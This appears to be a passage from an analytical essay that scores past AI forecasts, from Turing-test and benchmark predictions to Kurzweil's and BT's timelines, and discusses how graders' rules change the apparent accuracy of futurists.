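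Many of the Finnish judges took slang and missing commas as signs of a human. When they relied on language in this way, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they probed known weaknesses of language models.

### Whether the models have met the milestone

The AGI-09 question had no time limit. According to AI Impacts, some respondents asked for clarification, and the organisers encouraged them to think of a one-hour test because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one. Jones and Bergen's result therefore meets the five-minute version of the milestone but not the one-hour version the organisers had in mind.

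The Finnish games lasted long enough, but they were slow exchanges of written questions and answers, and judges asked only about five questions each. The small sample also matters because a machine passed if judges did not do significantly better than chance. With only 36 games, the results are compatible with judges having a true success rate of about two-thirds. GPT-4.5's result is much stronger statistically, since judges preferred it to real people in 185 of 254 games, which a small sample can't explain.

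Critics can also object that if GPT-4.5 fails without a scripted persona, the script's writer deserves some of the credit when it passes. This is a reasonable complaint about the first study, but Segersven and Henttonen's model wrote its own script and still passed. A script might help by hiding the machine's abilities, which the AGI-09 respondent had said would be necessary. Jones and Bergen found that judges were unusually accurate when they picked a witness as the human for not knowing something any AI should know.

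Harder tests may give different results. Segersven had earlier worked on a test with rock climbers, in which a language model used climbing slang fluently but was unconvincing on fear and training. In three-party tests with older models, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. No large study has yet given specialists an hour to question a current model.

It is also unclear how much a pass shows about intelligence. Jones and Bergen say the test measures how humanlike a machine seems. Their judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. This is a serious objection to treating a pass as evidence of human-level AI. It matters less for scoring the survey, because Goertzel and colleagues defined the milestone as carrying on a conversation. The fairest reading is that a machine passed a short test in 2025, and that there is one small, favourable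 result from 2026 for a long test.

### Scoring the forecasts

BT's 2005 timeline predicted that 95% of people would be unable to distinguish chatbots from humans by 2006–2010. Neild and Pearson did not define a test, but a three-party game gives a rough one. If 95% of judges can only guess and the other 5% are always right, judges will mistake the machine for the human in 0.95 × 50%, or 47.5%, of games. Judges chose GPT-4.5 with its persona much more often than this in both groups, but the students chose Llama slightly less often. These averages don't show how many individuals could tell the difference, but 2025 is a defensible date for short chats. BT's forecast was therefore 17 years too early, measured from the middle of its window.

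| Forecast | Date or window | Outcome | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT: chatbots fool 95% of people | 2006–2010 | 2025, short chats | +17 |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | 2025, short test | −4 |
| AGI-09: third-grade work | 50% by 2030 | 2023 at the latest, exams only | −7 or lower |
| AGI-09: Turing test, five minutes | 50% by 2040 | 2025 | −15 |
| AGI-09: Turing test, one hour | 50% by 2040 | one small study in 2026 | −14 if it counts |
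| AGI-09: Nobel-quality science | 50% by 2045 | disputed | depends on the rules |

The Nobel entry is in dispute because the results of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 chemistry prize. But people chose the problem and designed the program to solve it, so most readers would probably not count AlphaFold as a scientist.

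Passing the Turing test in 2025 is consistent with the AGI-09 group's forecast. Its median estimates were a 10% chance by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. Spreading the additional 40% evenly over those twenty years gives about a 20% chance by the end of 2025, which is too high for a pass by then to be surprising.

The outcome still favours people who gave a higher probability to an early pass of the Turing test. But it is only one event, and its date depends on how long the conversation has to be.

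The other surveys have produced even fewer results to score. By late 2026 no machine could do most human professions, so Müller and Bostrom's combined 10% date of 2022 had passed without human-level AI. Kruel's 10% date of 2025 had probably passed without it too, although the best models were good enough at mathematics and programming for someone to argue otherwise. Respondents had given a 90% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by these dates. Because the surveys asked about nearly the same event, the two results provide little more evidence than one would. All the 50% dates for human-level AI were still in the future.

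## Forecasts that proved too late

The AGI-09 respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test about 15 years later than one did, at least in short chats. Others in the 2000s also underestimated machines, including the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who explained their reasoning clearly enough for readers to see where it went wrong.

### Driving and unwritten rules

In *The New Division of Labor*, their 2004 book on which jobs computers would take over, Levy and Murnane expected people to go on driving lorries. They gave the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic, and found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the full set of rules that a driver follows. Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* ranks this turn among the hardest manoeuvres for any driver, who has to find a gap in fast traffic with no signal to stop it.

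They had published the model behind this argument a year earlier with David Autor. As Levy (2021), a different Levy, summarises it, a routine task is "methodical repetition of an unwavering procedure", such as fixing the same part into place on an assembly line. A programmer can write that procedure down, but people understand the rules of nonroutine tasks less clearly, so computers are less likely to replace the workers who do them. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, traced the difficulty to an observation the philosopher Michael Polanyi made in 1966, that "We can know more than we can tell". One of Polanyi's examples was a driver's skill.

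Levy and Murnane's argument works only if a computer must follow rules that a person has stated. An engineer who can't state a rule can instead collect thousands of examples and let an algorithm find a pattern in them. Stanford's car used this method in DARPA's 2005 desert race. Two years later, six cars handled moving traffic on closed streets, and driverless taxis have carried the public since 2020. Levy and Murnane gave no date, so the error in their forecast can't be measured in years, but they did give a reason, and a reader could have seen by 2007 that it was failing.

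Their 2003 model with Autor had put cleaning in the same category as truck driving, and the pessimism about automating cleaning has held up much better. The main obstacles to a cleaning robot, however, are clumsy hands and a lack of touch data, with unwritten rules a smaller part of the problem.

### Hanson's centuries

Robin Hanson asked experts how far their own subfield had come in 20 years, and their answers implied much later dates than surveys that asked about the future. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he started with his own field, where he saw no acceleration over 20 years and thought progress might even have slowed since Judea Pearl's influential 1988 book on reasoning under uncertainty. Colleagues at a conference roughly agreed that their field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability. Hanson concluded that at least a century remained, and maybe a great many centuries.

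If a subfield has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years, a steady rate gives:

years remaining = 20 × (1 − *f*) / *f*

This is 180 years if *f* is 10% and 380 years if *f* is 5%. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts about 15 experts in Hanson's survey, from subfields including analogical reasoning and language processing. It also notes that general AI might not need every subfield to reach human level.

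A steady rate of progress also implies an enormous increase in computing power. Computing per dollar doubled about every two years, so researchers could buy roughly 1,000 times as much for the same money by the end of the 20 years the experts were describing. If that growth continued for another 372 years, a typical result of Hanson's method, computing per dollar would increase by a factor of about 10⁵⁶, which is about a million times the number of atoms in the Earth. Nobody had a good reason to think that human-level AI needed such an increase.

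The more practical problem is that one method can serve many subfields. Suppose 15 subfields have each covered 5% of the distance in 20 years, or 0.25% a year. If each has to find its own methods, some will be lucky and others unlucky, and the median estimate will be fairly reliable. But suppose that ten years later a single new method raises the rate in all 15 to 3% a year. Each subfield then covers the remaining 92.5% in 31 years, so the total is 41 years instead of 380. Asking more experts would not have helped, because the new method makes all their estimates wrong.

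Something like this began soon after Hanson published his estimate in August 2012. That autumn, the University of Toronto's neural network won the image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a few years, researchers were also using neural networks for speech, translation and board games.

Hanson wanted to avoid the optimism of direct forecasts, but AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that the answers he collected may also have differed so much from those in other surveys because he influenced them. He collected them in conversation, and they agreed with what he already thought.

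### Exam questions as a forecasting target

When Pearson forecast in 2001 that machines would pass exams, he had no record of their past marks to extrapolate from. Twenty years later, forecasters had benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests and is not multiple choice. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level, so it resembles the series of increasingly advanced exams in BT's timeline.

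In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score AI systems would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
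| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both exam results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. They had expected MATH scores to reach 52% only in June 2025, so their four-year forecast was about three years too late. Their forecast for the altered images, however, was slightly too high.

The MATH result came out on the day the forecast closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published its model Minerva a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been judged too optimistic. Luck can make a forecast with a single cut-off date look much better or worse. In this case, though, the same forecast would have been far too low for July.

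The participants had some excuses. The average payout was only about $80 per benchmark, and the site limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had also paid a group of respected forecasters about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3%.

Forecasts for the second year were more accurate. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH record of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his July 2022 forecast, and the MMLU record at the 66th. Forecasters on the site Metaculus did about as well, but Hypermind's participants again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

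### A gold medal at the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a harder test than MATH. Contestants under 20 write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win gold, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts someone as a superforecaster if, for example, they finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

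Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points out of 42 (Chen 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). A year earlier, Google's system had solved four of the six problems but took two to three days.

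In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced that their AI models had scored full marks. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. Xiaohongshu said that it received the problems after the contestants had finished, worked within a time limit and sent its solutions to the organisers for marking. These are the company's claims about its own model, but the 2025 results had already shown that the forecast was too late.

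Forecasters in the tournament also underestimated language models' scores on three benchmarks.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But better language models caused all four, so it is fairer to count them as one large mistake than as four. The experts gave the outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so their forecasts were more accurate.

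Across all 38 tournament questions with known answers by 2025, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such a rule works well.

### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy experts, and in 2026 it wrote that recent benchmark scores suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The panel's forecasts for the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, give some idea of how. METR's 80% horizon is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

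The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, started from a time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave it a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. It would then multiply by about 2.3 within months but take up to four more years to multiply by 2.4. At the pace the experts expected for 2026, it would pass eight hours in 2027. The later date depends on a slowdown, which they may have had good reasons to expect.

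The institute's summaries of its panels have also drawn complaints. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that it had reported a 28% chance of slow progress, when respondents had only estimated the chance that slow progress would be the best match among three scenarios. The institute agreed to correct this. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputed the institute's description of superforecasters as "bullish" about when AI would beat its forecasting benchmark. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had matched superforecasters on that benchmark. Dominus (2026) replied in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the market prices they were shown, so matching one another proved less than it seemed.

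### Surveyed dates since 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at major machine-learning conferences. They asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the date by which respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening, in this survey and later ones.

| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% date |
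|---|---|---|
| 2016 | machine-learning researchers | 2061 |
| 2019 | machine-learning researchers | 2060 |
| 2022 | machine-learning researchers | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 |
| 2026 | the Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2050 |

The forecast date hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years closer in a single year. ChatGPT was released between Grace's last two surveys. The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined forecast had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to mean much.

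The panel in the 2026 row answered a different question about general AI, and its date assumes that general AI arrives before 2100, so the row is not a step backwards. The superforecasters in the same survey gave 2047.

The wording of a survey question can change forecasts more than several years of AI progress does. Grace's team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The 50% date for occupations was 2138 in the 2016 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. Both were about 70 years or more after the date for tasks, although the two dates should be about the same because an occupation is a set of tasks.

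Grace's 2016 respondents also predicted dates for 32 specific milestones, which are easier to check. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded these forecasts in 2023, found six too early and six too late, and judged the group "just right" overall. Respondents had expected a machine to write a good high-school essay in about 2026, and it happened three or four years sooner. They had also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but none had done so when Asterisk checked.

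Forecasters who publish frequent updates have switched more than once between moving their dates later and moving them earlier. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, only one forecaster moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Each group of revisions followed the news of the previous few months.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 that were too early

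Many forecasts were still too early, especially those about robots. In June 2024 Elon Musk expected more than 1,000 of Tesla's humanoid robots to be working in its factories in 2025. In January 2026 he told investors that the robot was still in research and development and was not doing much useful factory work.

Forecasts about how quickly AI would change ordinary work were also inaccurate. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn Google, which had some of the best models, said that AI was writing about half of its code. Amodei's forecast was too early for the industry as a whole, although he was right that the share was rising fast.

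A survey at the start of 2025 allows a fairer comparison because the same people forecast both benchmarks and real-world effects. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 appear below, with results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

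| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
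| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Even these enthusiasts overestimated only one of the four benchmarks, public concern, partly because some expected AI to disrupt the job market sooner. They forecast about half the actual revenue, so forecasters don't always overestimate economic effects. Customers may, however, have paid for AI without it changing their businesses much.

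### Why the benchmark forecasts were late

Forecasters may have overcorrected. Forecasts that proved too early had embarrassed AI researchers since the 1960s, so a cautious person in 2022 would have added extra years. The tournament results partly fit this explanation, because the same participants were too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

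If embarrassment were the cause, however, AI experts should have been the most cautious, but superforecasters gave later dates. Superforecasters might still have overcorrected by relying on the long record of failed AI forecasts, but overcorrection explains other results less well. The 2016 respondents were too early about as often as they were too late, and Open Philanthropy found no overall bias when it checked a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. Overcorrection should also have made robot forecasts too late, but many were too early. Overcorrection probably influenced some individuals without being the main cause.

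A second explanation is that machines can master a set of questions more easily than a job. Questions have definite answers, and developers can practise on similar ones. Epoch AI notes that a benchmark of machine-learning research problems gives quick feedback and has few tasks running at once, unlike a real project with millions of lines of code. This helps explain why machines won olympiad gold before they could fold shirts as fast as a shop assistant.

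It doesn't directly explain the late forecasts for MATH, because those forecasters were asked about the questions, not about a mathematician's job. They may have judged the questions by how hard people find them. When MATH appeared, someone told its creators that it was pointless because the problems were far beyond what models could do. Pearson's school ladder contains the same mistake, but here it makes the dates too late instead of too early.

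The growth in spending explains more. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $65 million among experts. OpenAI had already spent more than $100 million in secret to train GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022, while the tournament was still running. Steinhardt attributes most of the next year's gain on MMLU to larger models and more training data, which the extra money paid for.

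People who extended the spending trend got earlier dates. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a model by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends. The model estimates when there will be enough computing power to train an AI that transforms the economy. With historical trends as inputs, its median date was 2036, more than a decade before the researchers' survey date of 2047. Epoch did not present this as its considered view, and 2036 may also be wrong.

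Forecasts were most often too late where a general method, plentiful data and fast-growing budgets came together. Money alone was not enough. Google trained Minerva on a large collection of mathematical text and had it write out its reasoning step by step, and both helped it on the MATH benchmark. Home robots lacked records of touch, which companies could not buy because hardly anyone had made them. Moving every AI date earlier because the olympiad forecasts were too late would repeat the error of treating all kinds of AI progress as one.

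## How old forecasts are graded

Graders have given Kurzweil's forecasts success rates from 7% to 86%. The 86% is Kurzweil's own figure. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009, 2019 and later years, and in October 2010 he reported that 127 of his 147 forecasts for 2009 were correct or "essentially correct". The 7% comes from Dan Luu, a programmer who checked the records of well-known futurists in 2022.

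Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the study of 257 AI predictions, recruited volunteers to grade Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009, and their results fell between those of other graders. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes the grading. Armstrong repeated the exercise with the forecasts for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the percentages.

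| Grader | What they graded | True | True or nearly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 forecasts for 2009 | 78% | 86% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements about 2009 | 27% | 42% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 statements about 2019 | 12% | 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 entries from Wikipedia, for dates up to 2019 | 7% | not counted |

The graders mostly agreed about what technology existed. They disagreed about what Kurzweil had forecast, and how close he had to come.

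### Wording and lists

The 86% figure came to be cited with a different list of predictions from the one it graded. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, wrote that Kurzweil had made 147 predictions "since the 1990's" and linked to a Wikipedia page. Luu graded the page as it stood when Diamandis's article came out. It covered dates from 1985 to 2019 and had only about 15 entries for 2009, so Luu's 7% is not a second grading of the 147 forecasts.

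Wikipedia's editors had also changed the wording of Kurzweil's forecast. He wrote that computers with sharp displays would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to a thin book. In the Wikipedia version, people use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked that version wrong because only the book-sized computers were in use, and a forecast joined by "and" needs every part to be true. Kurzweil called his original "essentially correct" and pointed to music players and a wrist computer. The original is still doubtful, but it is a weaker claim about what people would be using.

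A grader should choose which forecasts to grade before looking at outcomes, because hits are easier to remember. As Luu points out, someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right can look like a great forecaster by listing only those 20. Kurzweil makes the opposite complaint about a critic who listed three of his accurate forecasts and five supposedly false ones, and ignored nearly all the rest. Both are good reasons to grade every forecast or a random sample.

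Even a grader who uses the whole text has to decide where one forecast ends and the next begins. Kurzweil earlier counted 108 forecasts for 2009 and judged 102 of them, or 94%, correct. He later counted 147, and Armstrong divided the same material into 172. Kurzweil predicted in one sentence that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and in the next that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's 2013 post about the results, had marked the first statement false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore gets one out of two if the statements are counted separately, but zero out of one if they are counted as a single forecast about roads.

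Splitting a forecast into separate statements can leave fragments that make no sense alone. One of the 105 statements taken from Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 began "The issue is complicated by" and then mentioned employees' learning. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked what Kurzweil was talking about and wondered whether he meant distinguishing useful work from shirking.

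### What counts as true

Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 some computer displays would project images directly onto the eye. He counts this as true because such displays existed and some American soldiers used them. Luu rejects a similar forecast about displays in eyeglasses because pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999. If limited military use is enough, that forecast was already true when Kurzweil made it.

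Words like "common" leave even more room for interpretation. Kurzweil had forecast that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, and his evidence includes a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Few people in 1999 would have understood "embedded in clothing" to mean carried in a pocket. He also marked as correct his forecast that most portable computers would have no keyboard, counting music players and cameras as computers.

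Armstrong told his volunteers to judge whether a forecast would have been useful to someone planning for the future in 1999, rather than whether it looked impressive in hindsight. For example, a forecast of computerised shirts would not have helped a clothing manufacturer prepare for a world where people carried computers in their pockets instead.

### Off by a few years

Kurzweil counted 127 of his forecasts as successes. He considered 115 of them entirely correct by the end of 2009 and thought the other 12 were likely to come true within a year or two. Including those 12 raises his score from 78% to 86%, but it also means he graded old forecasts partly by making new ones. He could have left the 12 open and checked them in 2012.

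Kurzweil had a better argument for leniency toward forecasts that miss by a few years. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, under detailed rules they had negotiated. In a film Kurzweil was making, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would then win the bet, but asks whose vision of the future would have been right, since Kapor's criticism implied that Kurzweil was off by centuries.

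If the only choice is between 2029 and several centuries later, a pass in 2033 favours Kurzweil. But his date would still be wrong, and a company that spent its last money preparing for 2029 could be bankrupt by 2033.

A grader can reasonably allow forecasts to come true a little late, as long as the allowance is set in advance. Armstrong counted a forecast for 2009 as true if it was true by 2011, because Kurzweil had obviously chosen 2009 as a round ten years ahead. A fixed allowance favours people who forecast the near future, because being three years late is a larger error for a forecast made five years ahead than for one made thirty years ahead.

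### Who does the grading

The nine volunteers who graded the 2009 forecasts received the 172 statements in random order and worked down the list as far as they wanted, and one graded all of them. Together they gave 531 ratings, about three per statement, on a scale from true to false with "cannot decide" in the middle. Giving each volunteer equal weight, instead of each rating, changed the percentages by only about one point, so the volunteer who graded everything did not determine the result.

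Volunteers on a site called Youtopia rated only 30% of the forecasts true or weakly true, compared with 42% among the main group of graders. Armstrong and colleagues trust the Youtopia result less because that grading was neither blinded nor randomised. Armstrong had also graded ten randomly chosen forecasts himself and found five at least partly true.

Luu doubts that readers of the forum LessWrong, where Armstrong found many of his graders, are reliable judges. He prefers the method of Arb Research, a consultancy that checked its graders' answers and paid a bounty for each error outsiders found. Armstrong's volunteers also knew whose forecasts they were grading, so their opinion of Kurzweil could affect close decisions. A stricter test would mix Kurzweil's statements with other people's and remove the names.

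The 2019 exercise was much larger, with 34 volunteers and 3,078 ratings. Twelve per cent of the ratings were "true", and Luu objects to people reading this as 12% of the forecasts being true. If ten people grade ten forecasts, and each forecast gets one rating of "true" and nine of "false", then 10% of the ratings are "true" but no forecast is rated "true" by a majority.

Luu instead averaged each statement's grades on the scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false) and rounded the result. Three of the 105 statements, or about 3%, came out as true, and 32 as false. The arithmetic is correct, but the test is severe. If everyone who disagrees answers "false", a statement needs "true" from at least 30 of 34 graders to average below 1.5 and so count as true. A majority vote would be a fairer compromise and would probably give a figure above 3%.

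All these methods treat easy and hard forecasts alike. The volunteers' highest-rated statement about 2019 was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. Luu found that Kurzweil's successes on the Wikipedia list tended to be similarly safe, such as the forecast that the world economy would not collapse. He contrasts this with the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Such a record shows good judgement about which bets to accept, but it gives little idea of what the future will look like.

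### Grading BT's timeline

Press reports have credited Pearson with getting about 85% of his short-range forecasts right. The figure may refer to BT's earlier timelines, since BT claimed a high accuracy rate for them in 2005. There is no known published list of the forecasts and verdicts behind the 85% figure, so readers cannot check how many forecasts it covers, who graded them, or how many years "short-range" means.

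The 2005 timeline can show how much such a figure depends on the rules. To avoid cherry-picking, the sample here is every line in its AI section that begins with "AI" and has a window ending by 2020. Five of these 15 lines have no single clear meaning, so they need to be removed before grading. "AI football manager" could refer to a real club or a computer game, and "AI companies illegally cloned" could mean many things. The other three unclear lines are about AI football teams, AI students and technology that imitates the brain's thinking.

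The table lists grades for the remaining ten. For the exam entries, "passes" means passing marks on written questions in a laboratory, and for the two degrees it means passing marks in most of the courses tested.

| Entry from Neild and Pearson | Window | First happened | Inside window | Within five years | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that 95% of people can't tell from humans | 2006–2010 | 2025, short chats | no | no | yes |
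| Pop group gets a top 10 hit | 2006–2010 | none known in the main UK chart | no | no | no |
| Passes GCSE | 2008–2012 | 2023 | no | no | yes |
| Classroom assistants | 2008–2012 | 2023, for help across subjects | no | no | yes |
| Passes A level | 2011–2015 | 2023 | no | no | yes |
| Teachers get better results than most humans | 2013–2017 | not shown in ordinary schools | no | no | no |
| Noticed as a source of redundancy | 2013–2017 | 2017 | yes | yes | yes |
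| Gains degree | 2013–2017 | 2024 | no | no | yes |
| Gains master's degree | 2016–2020 | 2024 | no | yes | yes |
| Member of parliament | 2016–2020 | none | no | no | no |
| **Success rate** | | | **10%** | **20%** | **70%** |

The entry about redundancy is the only strict success. At the start of 2017, newspapers around the world reported that the Japanese insurer Fukoku Mutual Life was replacing 34 office staff with an AI system. This entry is also one of the easiest to satisfy, because AI only had to "start being noticed".

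The same model did the work for a first degree and a master's in the same year. Only the master's forecast counts as a success under the five-year rule, because Neild and Pearson had predicted that degree for a later year. A ten-year allowance would raise the success rate to 40%, and a fifteen-year allowance would raise it to 70%.

How a grader defines "passes" and "gains" matters even more. If a machine must receive an actual certificate, all four exam entries fail and the rate for 2026 falls from 70% to 30%. A harsh grader could also count the five discarded lines as failures and get 7% under the strict rule. A friendly grader could probably find some sense in which all five came true by 2026 and get 12 out of 15, or 80%. The friendly grader would then be close to the 85% reported in the press without having said anything false about any technology.

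These grades have a weakness, since anyone who writes the rules in 2026 already knows the outcomes. Language models account for six of the seven successes by 2026, so the 70% success rate is weaker evidence of general foresight than seven unrelated successes would be.

### Karnofsky and Luu

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether people who think about the distant future predict it better than chance. He asked Arb Research to grade forecasts from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three", a reputation based on their stories rather than the accuracy of their forecasts. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) reports the results for forecasts at least 30 years ahead. The last column counts unclear cases as wrong.

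| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Rate with unclear cases as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record is impressive because many of his forecasts were not obvious. In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to study documents and read books. Heinlein did much worse on hard questions, getting one of 17 right. Karnofsky rates Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", saying his forecasts were too aggressive but included some notable hits.

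Luu objects that Karnofsky is too generous to the forecasters at every stage. Karnofsky left out near misses instead of counting them as wrong. Arb's graders had given the mark "unambiguously right" to a statement that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could contradict, and to a passage on computers in sport that consisted of questions. Most of the forecasts had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated forecasts.

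Even when near misses count against the three writers, Luu still agrees that they did significantly better than the futurists he graded himself, the best of whom scored 10%. He and Karnofsky disagree more about what this implies for forecasts of advanced AI. Karnofsky argues that Open Philanthropy's researchers should do better than novelists writing casually, because they spent thousands of hours on their forecasts and trained themselves in calibration. He thinks their conclusions deserve serious attention even if they only do as well as Asimov.

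Luu replies that probabilities don't help if the model behind them is weak. In the Open Philanthropy model he examined, the chance of AI that transforms the world ranges from 34% to 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing becomes. He says nobody with deep knowledge of chip design produced that estimate. Kurzweil's hardware forecasts had the same weakness, since a small change in the doubling time moved the date by years.

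Neither assessment has a good baseline. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for telling a fine record from a bad one. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested asking non-experts in advance which of a futurist's forecasts they agree with, then comparing their record with the futurist's ten years later. Another remembered reading Kurzweil's book at school when it came out and noting in the margins whether each forecast seemed right, and offered to look for the copy.

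Karnofsky's standard works for deciding whether a technology is worth thinking about at all, because a writer who is right about surprising things 40% of the time is useful for that. The standard works much less well for timeline forecasts, which are mainly claims about dates. Luu's strict reading is the better guide for those, although the 7% accuracy score he gave Kurzweil would be more convincing if he had graded the book instead of Wikipedia's summary.

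### "No earlier than" and "by"

Brooks wrote his 2018 forecasts in a form that avoids some of these arguments. "NET 2030" means something will happen no earlier than 2030, and "BY 2040" means it will happen by then. "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. He copies the original tables into each scorecard without changing the dates, and colours an entry green if it was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

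When Brooks writes "NET 2030", he means no earlier than 2030, so he was too pessimistic if the event happens in 2027. If it never happens, the forecast is still true, so a forecaster could write "NET 2100" beside everything and look perfect for decades. Brooks partly deals with this by using light blue for events that still haven't happened years after a correct NET date. "BY 2040" is riskier for an optimist because it is wrong if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2040.

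In this notation, BT's GCSE forecast would be "NET 2008, BY 2012", and Pearson's statement to Lee about a degree would be "BY 2011". Brooks gave both dates for only a few entries. Most of his AI forecasts have only a NET date, so they are far more useful for checking whether he was too pessimistic than whether he was too optimistic.

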